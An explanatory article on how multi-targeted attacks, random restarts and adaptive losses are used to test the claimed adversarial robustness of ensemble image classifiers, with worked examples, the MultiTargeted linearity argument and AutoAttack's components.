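# Multi-targeted attacks and random restarts in tests of ensemble defenses

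## What ensemble defenses claim and how attacks test them

An ensemble defense is an image classifier that combines several neural networks, called members, in the hope that no small change to a picture can fool enough of them at once. Researchers test the defense with attacks, which search for small changes that fool it, and count the pictures for which the attacks find none. One such attack, the multi-targeted attack, tries to get each picture classified as every wrong class in turn, usually repeating the search from several random starting points, a technique called random restarts.

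*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) reported that its ensemble still classified 57% of test images correctly under attack. The only practical way to check such a claim is to attack the same ensemble more carefully. When other researchers did so a year later, they measured an accuracy below 5%.

### What a failed attack proves

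An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. For images, the limit is usually ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any pixel when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Many evaluations use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and set ε at 0.031. That is about 8 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, too little for most people to notice.

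Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attack, so it depends on the attack as well as the classifier. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colors each), and an attacker may shift each one by up to ε in either direction. Even if every shift had to be exactly ε up or down, there would be 2^3072 possible perturbed images. An attack can try only a tiny fraction of them, so when it fails, adversarial examples may still exist among the images it didn't try. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) starts from this observation.

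Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works. The attacker has the easier job of finding one that does. Random testing gives the defender little help, since they calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

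All the attacks discussed here assume white-box access, meaning the evaluator knows the networks' architecture and weights. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a design should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A defense that survives a white-box attacker will also survive one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

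### One step of projected gradient descent

A classifier network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the prediction, so an attack that only checks whether the prediction is wrong has no useful gradient to follow. Attacks instead use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog, 1.1 for frog and less for everything else. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, here 3.2 − 5.0 = −1.8. When it rises above zero, the classifier no longer predicts "cat".

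The usual way to climb is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It ascends the loss, despite the name.) Each step computes

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where x_t is the picture after t steps, y the true label, L the surrogate loss and α the step size. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes when that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and Proj moves any value that has strayed outside the allowed region back to its edge.

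If ε = 0.031 and α = 0.003, a pixel value that was 0.500 in the original picture may range from 0.469 to 0.531. PGD starts from a random point in the allowed region, where this value might be 0.480. If the gradient there is −0.02, raising the value would lower the loss, so the step subtracts 0.003 and the value becomes 0.477. Another value, also 0.500 originally, might start at 0.530 with a gradient of +0.0004. This gradient is much smaller, but the sign function discards its size, so the step still adds 0.003. The result, 0.533, is outside the allowed range, and Proj brings it back to 0.531. PGD updates all 3,072 values in this way at once, then computes a new gradient and repeats, typically for a hundred steps or more.

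Much of PGD's standing comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from single networks with usable gradients, and an ensemble's gradients may not be usable.

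### One wrong class or all of them

PGD-based attacks differ in which misclassification they try to cause. A single-objective attack uses one loss throughout, such as the margin loss, and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. On the cat picture, it would first push the model toward "dog", the wrong class with the highest score, and would switch to another wrong class if that class's score passed the score for "dog".

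A single-target attack picks one wrong class and tries to raise the logit difference, which is that class's logit minus the true-class logit. If the target is "frog", the difference starts at 1.1 − 5.0 = −3.9. Reaching a chosen class is harder than reaching just any wrong class, so success is strong evidence against the defense. Failure is much less informative, because on CIFAR-10 the attack leaves eight other wrong classes untried.

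A multi-targeted attack runs at least once for each of several wrong classes and succeeds if any run does. With ten classes, targeting every wrong class takes at least nine runs per picture, and the computation grows with the number of runs.

The terms "multi-target" and "multi-attack" also have other meanings in the literature. In *Multi-attacks*, for instance, Fort (2023) uses "multi-attack" for a single perturbation that makes a classifier assign many images, up to hundreds at once, each to its own chosen label.

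### Why researchers expected ensembles to help

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can draw very different boundaries between classes. Perdomo and Singer (2019) point out in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that a perturbation moving an image across one network's boundary may therefore not move it across another's. If the members of an ensemble err differently, the attacker has to find one perturbation that crosses several boundaries at once within the same ε.

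Networks often make the same mistakes. Adversarial examples made for one network frequently transfer, meaning that they also fool another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. Designers of ensembles have therefore tried to make the members differ. Verma and Swami gave each member a different task. In an error-correcting output code, each class has its own string of bits, and each member learns to predict only some of the bits. The ensemble then picks the class whose string best fits the predictions. They argued that correlated errors help gradient attacks, because the loss tends to rise fastest in directions that disturb several outputs at once. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes a related design, with codes chosen to make the members' tasks as different as possible so that examples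 made for one would not transfer to the others. *ATHENA* (2020) relied more on the number of members. It trained many weak defenses, each on images transformed in a different way, and combined them with a rule such as majority vote.

The expectation has some experimental support. Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and found that a single perturbation could redirect fewer pictures at once as the ensemble averaged more networks. But redirecting many pictures with one perturbation is much harder than fooling a classifier on one picture, so the support is indirect.

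He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had already reported a less encouraging result in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They tested whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one by attacking three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked. They measured distortion as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and compared how much distortion the attacker needed with and without the combination.

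- Feature squeezing compares a network's answers on the original picture, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version, and rejects the picture if they disagree too much. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on every picture, with 23% more distortion than the stronger of the two squeezing methods required alone. On CIFAR-10 the combination took less distortion than that method alone.
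- An ensemble of specialists joins one general classifier to many others that each know only some of the classes. On MNIST the attack got the general classifier and every relevant specialist to agree on a randomly chosen wrong class, again for every picture, at 81% more distortion than a single classifier needed.
- Three detectors of adversarial examples, which different groups had proposed independently, raised the necessary distortion on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, or by about 60%.

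Combining defenses usually made attacks somewhat harder, but not nearly enough to stop them. He et al. attribute this to transfer, though transfer was uneven in their own tests, where examples built against one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Their attacks started from only 100 images per dataset. All three combinations can reject a suspicious input instead of classifying it. Of the three, the specialists most closely resemble later ensembles.

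### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD relies on gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes its gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Rounding can cause it. Suppose a defense passes each member's score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At a score of 20, the sigmoid differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed slope is then zero, so the PGD step doesn't change the picture. An evaluator who looks only at the final accuracy would mistake the classifier for a robust one.

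Masking is common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. They traced the masking to operations with no usable derivative, randomness inside the defense, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. When they worked around these, six of the seven defenses failed completely and the seventh failed partially.

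Ensembles are especially prone to obscured gradients, because the rule that merges the members' outputs can obscure them too. The recent defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" merges predictions from several layers of one network, computed on noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. Its merging rule, CrossMax, rescales and sorts the scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran AutoAttack, a widely used ready-made set of attacks, which left 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD with 500 steps left 54%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, searched for adversarial examples on that easier model and fed them to the real defense, which cut robust accuracy to 33%. Averaging gradients over the defense's randomness, changing the loss and tuning the settings reduced it to 11%.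 They used only 100 test pictures, so each figure has an error of a few points, but the drop from 62% to 11% is much larger than that.

The successful attack there was adaptive, meaning it was designed for the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues consider results against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited value. Existing attacks and their default settings were developed against older defenses, so a new defense may defeat them by accident.

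### The 2020 study of thirteen defenses

The share of new defenses whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether defenses had become robust as a result. They chose thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and circumvented all of them.

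In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses", Tramèr et al. aimed to show how to develop a working attack, since earlier studies had mostly presented only the final, successful one. For each defense, they read the paper and source code, then formed and tested hypotheses about why the original evaluation might have been inadequate. They then constructed a loss suited to gradient descent, chose a method to optimize it, and repeated the process using what they had learned from the last attempt. They kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, adding complexity only when simpler attacks failed. The attacks required no new techniques. They concluded that the original evaluations were inadequate, but cautioned that this does not show the ideas behind the defenses are worthless. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses, and everyone who replied agreed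 that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own adjustments. That conclusion looks less settled now. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that a language-model agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as clean exercises, but only 9 of 51 in the messier code that researchers had released. These results come from early 2025 models and are a poor guide to how later ones would perform.

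Three of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked were ensembles. Of the three, they resorted to a multi-targeted attack only against Verma and Swami's. Another ensemble trained its members to disagree about the wrong classes, and they reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 48% to zero at ε = 0.01. The third, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers at different precisions, and they reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

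## Writing one attack loss for several models

PGD maximizes a single loss, but an ensemble produces several sets of logits, one for each member. To attack it, an evaluator first merges these into one score per class, using a formula whose output changes smoothly with the pixels. The evaluator then computes the surrogate loss from the merged scores.

Most ensembles merge their members in one of three ways, which Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, write as a single formula. For an ensemble of M members, the merged scores are

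$$f_E(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g\big(f_m(x)\big)$$

where f_m(x) stands for the logits of member m. If g leaves the logits as they are, the ensemble averages logits. If g is the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the total so that the results add up to 1, the ensemble averages probabilities. If g gives 1 to the member's top class and 0 to every other class, the ensemble takes a majority vote. The rule belongs to the defense, so the evaluator can't choose it, but may attack a substitute when the rule itself has poor gradients.

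### What each rule does to the gradient

Averaged logits are the easiest to attack. Their gradient is the average of the members' gradients, so every member, however confident, contributes to each PGD step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) recommended attacking several models at once by averaging their logits, with an adjustable weight for each model.

However, the members' logits have no common scale, so one member can dominate the sum. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it. The ensemble that summed their logits had 51.9% robust accuracy, lower than the 54.9% of its best member alone. On the attacked images, two members were still right about two-thirds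 of the time, but the third was right less than half the time, and its logits dominated the sum.

Averaging probabilities puts a softmax between each member and the loss. If a member gives a class the probability p, the slope of p with respect to that class's logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about one millionth at p = 0.999999. A member that is nearly certain therefore adds almost nothing to the combined gradient, even if its prediction is the one that most needs to change for the attack to succeed. The sign function in PGD doesn't fix this, because PGD adds up the members' gradients before taking the sign.

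Suppose an attack aims at one wrong class, A, to which three members give the probabilities 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. If the attack minimizes the negative logarithm of their average, the slope for the first member's A logit is 2.7 times the slope for each of the others, so the attack pushes hardest on the member that already predicts A. If it instead minimizes the average of the members' separate negative logarithms, the other two members each get a slope about six times that of the first. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) found that targeted attacks with averaged losses did better for the same number of steps. The averaged loss is also never smaller than the loss of the average probability, so making the averaged loss small makes the other small too.

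A majority vote, like a plain check for a wrong prediction, has no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues soften the vote by dividing the logits by 0.1 before the softmax. With two classes, a lead of 0.5 between the logits gives a probability of 62% under an ordinary softmax and 99% after the division. This is much closer to a real vote, but very confident members again have gradients close to zero.

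### When members err in different directions

Averaging can hide the fact that an attack has fooled most of the members. Take three members and three classes:

| | True class | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Member 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Members 1 and 2 are both confidently wrong, but the true class still wins the average because they favor different wrong classes. Averaging the logits gives the same winner here. A majority vote would end in a three-way tie.

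If member 2 moved its 0.85 from B to A, the average for A would rise to 0.58 and the ensemble would be wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual starting point for an attack loss, does not reward that move. It is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which stays at 0.37, so the loss is 1.00 both before and after. A margin computed on the averages does reward it, rising from −0.05 to +0.22. But the margin uses whichever wrong class has the highest average, and because A and B are level, an attack using it may raise A at one step and B at the next. A loss that targets A at every step would push both members toward the same error.

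This argument is based on the design of the averaging rule, not on measurements, so it doesn't show how often attacks on real ensembles stall in this way.

### When the loss and the vote disagree

An attacker who optimizes an average can also misjudge whether an attack succeeded when the defense takes a vote. Suppose two members give the wrong class A a probability of 0.55 and the true class 0.45, while the third gives the true class 1.0. A wins the vote two to one, so the attack has succeeded. But the average probability is 0.63 for the true class and 0.37 for A, so the attack has failed by the averaged loss.

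In the reverse case, two members give the true class 0.55 and A 0.45, and the third gives A 1.0. The true class wins the vote, but its average probability is only 0.37. An attack that could reach either state would end in this one because the averaged loss is higher here, even though the ensemble is wrong only in the other state.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimizer that finds the maximum may not produce an adversarial example. With gradient masking, by contrast, the loss may measure success well but be hard to maximize. More steps can help when optimization is slow, but they can't correct an inconsistent loss. Checking the ensemble's actual vote on every candidate image catches successes that the averaged loss doesn't reflect, but it doesn't guide the search toward them.

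The mismatch can inflate measured robust accuracy by several points. Devvrit and colleagues also combined their three networks by majority vote and attacked the vote in two ways, each time with a version of AutoAttack. One attack used the summed logits as a substitute for the vote and left 65.2% robust accuracy. The other left 57.3%. Each of its steps was a small one against a single member, the one that gave the true class the lowest probability among those still predicting it. When all three members had gone through the same kind of training, the gap between the two attacks shrank from eight points to four. With plain PGD against these similar members, however, the summed logits made the stronger attack, leaving 57.2% robust accuracy compared with 58.9% for the single-member steps.

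*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reports a larger gap for a two-member ensemble that Pinot and colleagues had proposed in 2020. The designers' attack left the ensemble with 60.7% accuracy, while adversarial examples made against the first member alone left it with 54.6%. That difference was already a warning about the designers' attack, since an attack that takes both members into account shouldn't do worse than one that ignores the second. An attack with a loss adapted to the ensemble reduced accuracy to 37.4%.

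### EMPIR: an inconsistent loss that worked

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) builds its voting ensemble around low-precision networks, which round their weights and the values passed between layers to a few bits. Two bits, for example, allow only four values. Such networks often withstand attacks better than full-precision ones but are less accurate on unaltered pictures, so EMPIR combines both kinds and aims to be both robust and accurate. Its CIFAR-10 ensemble of one full-precision and two low-precision networks classified 72.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 74.5% for the full-precision network alone.

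A vote has no gradient, so when Sen and colleagues tested their defense, EMPIR, they averaged the gradients of the members that had voted for the winning class at each step. After 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, EMPIR kept 13.5% accuracy and the full-precision network 10.7%. Even by the designers' own figures, the gain against PGD was about three points. Most of the reported benefit was against other attacks. Under one by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, EMPIR kept 48.5% accuracy and the full-precision network 13.4%.

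Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest loss they could think of. They averaged the three members' probabilities for each class and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the result:

$$\hat f(x)_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(f_1(x)_i + f_2(x)_i + f_3(x)_i\big), \qquad L(x, y) = -\log \hat f(x)_y$$

Rounding could have blocked the gradient, but the EMPIR code already replaced rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The attackers knew that their loss was inconsistent with the vote and planned to build a better one if it failed, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps without multi-targeting. They used ε = 0.031, less than a third of the change that the original test allowed.

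The result doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss, because the number of steps also changed, and that alone can greatly affect measured accuracy. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged the probabilities of two networks that had not been adversarially trained. They measured 38% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD and 2% after 500.

An inconsistent loss was probably good enough because EMPIR's members were all fragile. If an attack can push all three to the same wrong class, the average and the vote agree. Devvrit and colleagues' members had been adversarially trained and some of them resisted the attack, and a mismatched loss weakens the attack in that situation. So it makes sense to begin with a simple average, as long as the evaluator doesn't treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness. A similar shortcut helped Zhang and colleagues when they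 replaced CrossMax with a mean.

### Cross-entropy and margin loss

Cross-entropy worked on EMPIR, but it can fail when a network is very confident. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the true class. As the true class's probability approaches 1, every entry in the gradient approaches zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so for a single network this does little harm until rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, as can happen with a sigmoid.

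*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example of this failure in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. None of these networks had any defense, so saturation can occur even when nobody designs for it.

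The margin loss avoids the softmax, so its slope is −1 for the true-class logit and +1 for the highest wrong-class logit at any level of confidence. On one of the ballot networks, a version of PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 100% even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the picture with any other. True robust accuracy at that ε must be zero, and the same attack with the margin loss did reduce accuracy to zero. For a linear classifier and one of the larger networks, which didn't saturate in this way, the two losses gave almost identical figures at every ε.

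Large gaps between logits are a warning sign in ordinary image classifiers too. In another of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the top logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all the logits by a large constant doesn't change the predicted class, but it reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. A margin loss is safer when an evaluator sees gaps of this size, or operations such as the sigmoids and logarithms in Verma and Swami's ensemble. If the members are only moderately confident, cross-entropy is a reasonable first choice.

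A margin between an ensemble's averaged probabilities still passes through every member's softmax, so it can saturate just as cross-entropy does. Grefenstette and colleagues worried about this in their own defense, which averaged the probabilities of four members and used adversarial training on the ensemble as a whole. They computed the margin from each member's logits and tried several ways of combining the four losses. The mean worked best, slightly better than picking a member at random at each step and much better than using only the largest loss. The strongest attack left 49.7% accuracy. They then changed the ensemble to average logits, which removed the softmax, and measured 48.7%. The softmax apparently masked very little in that case, so averaged probabilities are a reason to check for masking but don't prove it.

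Researchers disagree about what to do with members that the attack has already fooled. An ordinary margin keeps rising as such a member becomes more wrong, which can draw the attack away from members that are still right. Perdomo and Singer warn that attacking the plain average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. They use a loss that stops changing once a member is wrong, and they give more weight to members that earlier perturbations failed to fool. Grefenstette and colleagues also tried clipping each member's loss, but found that it weakened their attack. Different aims may partly explain the disagreement. Perdomo and Singer's defender picks one classifier at random, so the attacker has to fool each of them, whereas an averaging ensemble can be wrong while most of its members are right. Yu and colleagues observed such cases in ensembles that average logits. Their attack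 repeatedly adjusts each member's weight according to how easy that member is to attack, and it reduced most of the ensembles they tested to zero or nearly zero accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02.

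## Attacking each wrong class in turn

Once an evaluator has merged the members' outputs into one score per class, an attack can treat the ensemble as a single classifier, but the evaluator still has to choose which wrong class to target. With the margin loss, the attack targets the wrong class with the highest logit at each step. Gowal and colleagues showed that this approach can miss adversarial examples, and proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD separately for each wrong class.

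### The loop over target classes

Each run maximizes the logit difference for one target class t:

$$L_t(x') = z_t(x') - z_y(x')$$

where x′ is the perturbed picture, y the true label and z the logits or, for an ensemble, the merged scores. The procedure is short:

1. List the target classes. In the full attack these are all the classes except y, so C classes give C − 1 targets.
2. For the first target, pick a random starting point in the allowed region and run PGD on L_t.
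3. After each step, check the classifier's prediction. If it is anything other than y, keep the perturbed picture and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next target. After the last one, repeat the list from new starting points if the compute allows.

The prediction in step 3 doesn't have to match the target. If a run aimed at "frog" makes the classifier predict "dog", it has still found an adversarial example. MultiTargeted therefore measures the same quantity as a single-objective attack, so an evaluator can compare the two results directly.

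Stopping at the first success saves a good deal of time, because once a picture is misclassified, the attack can skip the remaining targets. The loop therefore takes longest on the most robust classifiers. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, timed a loop over target classes against one run of a single-objective attack. The loop took 8.1 times as long on a CIFAR-10 network, where it succeeded on only 12% of the correctly classified pictures, and 5.1 times as long on a TinyImageNet network, where it succeeded on about half.

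Gowal and colleagues usually replaced the sign function in PGD with Adam, an optimizer that scales each pixel's step according to that pixel's recent gradients. They started with a step size of 0.1 and divided it by 10 halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They used these settings for every MultiTargeted attack because they found MultiTargeted less sensitive to them than ordinary PGD, which they tuned separately for each network. They found the sign function more efficient in some cases, such as networks with saturating sigmoids.

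For classifiers with many classes, they also define a variant that takes less computation because it targets only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. On the picture of the cat, where those classes are dog and frog for T = 2, the attack runs once for each of them and skips the other seven.

### How the leading class can mislead an attack

Gowal and colleagues explain the problem with an input that consists of a single number and a linear classifier with three classes. The attacker may change the input by any δ between −1 and +1. The following numbers reproduce the behavior they describe:

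| | δ = −1 | δ = 0 | δ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 minus true class | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Class 2 minus true class | +0.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Margin (the larger of the two) | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

An attack can reach only class 2, and only near δ = −1. However, class 1 has the highest score of the wrong classes wherever δ > 0, so an attack that starts there and maximizes the margin moves toward class 1, stops at δ = +1 with a margin of −0.2, and fails. An attack that starts where δ < 0 moves toward class 2 and succeeds. A random start falls there half the time, so at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

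MultiTargeted also uses two runs here, one for each wrong class. The run for class 1 always fails. In the run for class 2, the loss rises to the left from every starting point, so the attack reaches δ = −1 and succeeds.

The gap widens if the reachable class starts far behind. Suppose class 2's logit difference is −6.5 at δ = 0 and rises by 6.7 for each unit that δ falls. The difference still reaches +0.2 at δ = −1, but class 2 overtakes class 1 only when δ is below −0.73. Only 13% of random starts land there, so at least one of two succeeds about 25% of the time, while MultiTargeted still succeeds every time. Gowal and colleagues give the same 25% figure for their own harder example.

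These examples are contrived, so Gowal and colleagues also tested how often random linear classifiers behave like this. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, treated the class with the highest logit at zero as the true class, and again allowed changes of up to 1. Over a million repetitions with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed. MultiTargeted with two runs succeeds on all of these inputs.

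Ordinary PGD failed only when just one wrong class was reachable, and it still succeeded in 92.39% of those cases. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable. This must be true in one dimension, because if both classes lie in the same direction, every start leads there, and if they lie in opposite directions, both ends are adversarial. The two percentages imply that about half of the attackable inputs had only one reachable class. In tests with more classes, ordinary PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. Gowal and colleagues point out that a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is most likely to overestimate robustness on the models that look best.

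### Why one run per class is enough for a linear model

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted's perfect score in one dimension extends to inputs of any size under two conditions. The first is that the classifier is linear throughout the allowed region, so that its logits there are Wx′ + b for some fixed W and b. The second is that the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed pictures contains only allowed pictures. The usual region, set by ε, is convex. Under these conditions, MultiTargeted finds an optimal perturbation within C − 1 runs, where C is the number of classes.

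To see why, take one target. In a linear model, the gradient of its logit difference is the same at every point. Each PGD step therefore moves a given pixel value in the same direction as the step before, until the value reaches the edge of its range and stays there. With ε = 0.031 and a step size of 0.003, this takes at most 21 steps from any starting point. The run ends at the highest value that the logit difference can take:

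$$\max_{x'} L_t(x') = L_t(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}|$$

Here x is the original picture and g_{t,i} is the slope of the logit difference with respect to pixel value i. (The maximum is slightly lower if some pixel values are so close to 0 or 1 that they can't move by the full ε.)

At every point, the margin equals the largest of the C − 1 logit differences. Its maximum over the region is therefore the maximum of one of those differences, and the run for that class reaches it. If this maximum is negative, no adversarial example exists within ε. A failed MultiTargeted attack on a linear model thus proves robustness on that image, but a failed attack on a real network cannot.

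Maximizing the margin directly gives no such guarantee. The largest of several linear functions is convex, like the V shape in the table above, and can have separate peaks in different corners of the region, so the peak PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Switching to cross-entropy doesn't remove the problem, because it is also convex for a linear model.

Gowal and colleagues note that the proof needs only strictly monotonic logit differences, not fully linear ones. If every slope keeps the same sign throughout the region, PGD moves toward the same corner from any start, even if the slopes vary in size.

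### Where the guarantee fails

In a region that isn't convex, PGD can get stuck in a pocket of the boundary, because each further gradient step leaves the region and the projection brings it back. Gowal and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional example with a linear classifier in which more starting points lead to the worst case under the margin loss than under MultiTargeted. When they shifted the input slightly, MultiTargeted did better. A nonconvex region might arise when a defense rejects suspicious inputs, since the images it accepts can form a region of any shape.

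Curvature is the more serious problem for most image classifiers. If a network's gradients change direction within ε, even a single logit difference can have several peaks, so one run per target may stop at a low one. The attack then needs many starting points for each target, but splitting a fixed number of restarts among nine targets leaves fewer for each.

To measure curvature, Gowal and colleagues computed the gradient of each logit at a hundred random points around a test picture and checked how many independent directions the gradients covered. For a linear model there is only one. The CIFAR-10 networks they tested came fairly close to this, but their larger MNIST networks, at ε = 0.3, did not. On one of those larger networks, ordinary PGD was stronger than MultiTargeted for the same compute, leaving 92.0% accuracy rather than 93.0%. MultiTargeted was slightly stronger on a smaller,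 more nearly linear MNIST network.

They also argue that MultiTargeted would find the optimum whenever the set of logits that the allowed pictures can produce is convex. That condition seems too weak, and local linearity is the safer assumption. In a continuous two-class network with one logit fixed at zero, the other logit covers an unbroken interval of values, which is convex. Yet that logit can rise and fall many times as the picture changes, so PGD can get stuck at a local peak.

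An evaluator who doesn't know how curved a network is can include the margin as one more loss. Gowal and colleagues describe such a combined attack. With ten classes, it cycles through the nine logit differences and the margin, which takes about 11% more computation than MultiTargeted alone.

Other measurements partly support near-linearity. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) tested robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 100 and 1,000 classes. They moved from each test picture to the edge of the allowed region and recorded how much the gradient changed. It hardly changed in random directions. Along the gradient, the direction an attack would follow, small changes added up to a larger one, although the logits stayed close to the straight-line prediction in the examples they plotted. The logits looked less linear on a picture that was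 hard to attack, and they suspect that networks are less linear around such pictures in general. If so, the theorem is least reliable for the pictures that survive simpler attacks, which determine the final robust accuracy.

### When the guarantee covers an ensemble

The theorem applies to an ensemble if the merged scores are linear in the pixels. Averaging logits preserves this. If each of M members is linear throughout the allowed region, the ensemble's logits are

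$$f_E(x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(W_m x' + b_m\big) = \bar{W}x' + \bar{b}$$

where W̄ and b̄ are the averages of the members' weights and biases. This is another linear model, so C − 1 runs find the optimal perturbation however many members there are. Each step costs M times as much, because it needs a gradient from every member, but the number of runs doesn't grow. The same holds for a weighted average with fixed weights.

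Real members are only approximately linear, but averaging them doesn't make the approximation worse. If every member's logit difference stays within η of a linear function, the averaged difference stays within η of the average of those functions. An attack that chooses the corner where this average function is highest then comes within 2η of the highest possible averaged difference. The errors may partly cancel if the members curve in different ways.

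The premise fails when the ensemble averages probabilities, even if every member is linear. Suppose three members separate two classes, and the input is again a single number that may change by δ between −1 and +1. Two members have a logit difference (wrong class minus true class) of 20δ − 6, and the third has −20δ − 6. The average logit difference is (20δ − 18)/3, which increases with δ and is positive at δ = +1, so a single run on it succeeds from any starting point.

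If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, the softmax flattens each member's output at nearly 0 or nearly 1. At δ = +1 two members are wrong and the average probability of the wrong class is 0.67. At δ = −1 only the third is wrong and the average is 0.33. Between these two points the average drops almost to zero. A run that starts to the left of about δ = −0.02 climbs to the lower peak and fails, so about half of all random starts fail. Only a new starting point helps, because there is only one wrong class to target.

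The premise fails completely for a majority vote, which has no useful gradient. If the evaluator attacks the averaged logits instead, the guarantee applies to those logits, not to the vote.

Sigmoids inside an ensemble have the same effect as the softmax. Verma and Swami's design uses sigmoids, so Tramèr and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee that a multi-targeted attack would work when they tried one on it.

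### The targeted attacks in AutoAttack

Most evaluators who attack several wrong classes do so through AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to change. The copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, lists the current standard settings. The costs come from Melamed and colleagues, who counted how many times each attack runs the network forward or backward on a picture that withstands it:

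| Attack | What it optimizes | Target classes | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Cross-entropy | None | 200 |
| APGD-T | Scaled logit difference | 9 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | Distance to a class boundary | 9 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | Random changes, without gradients | None | 5,000 |

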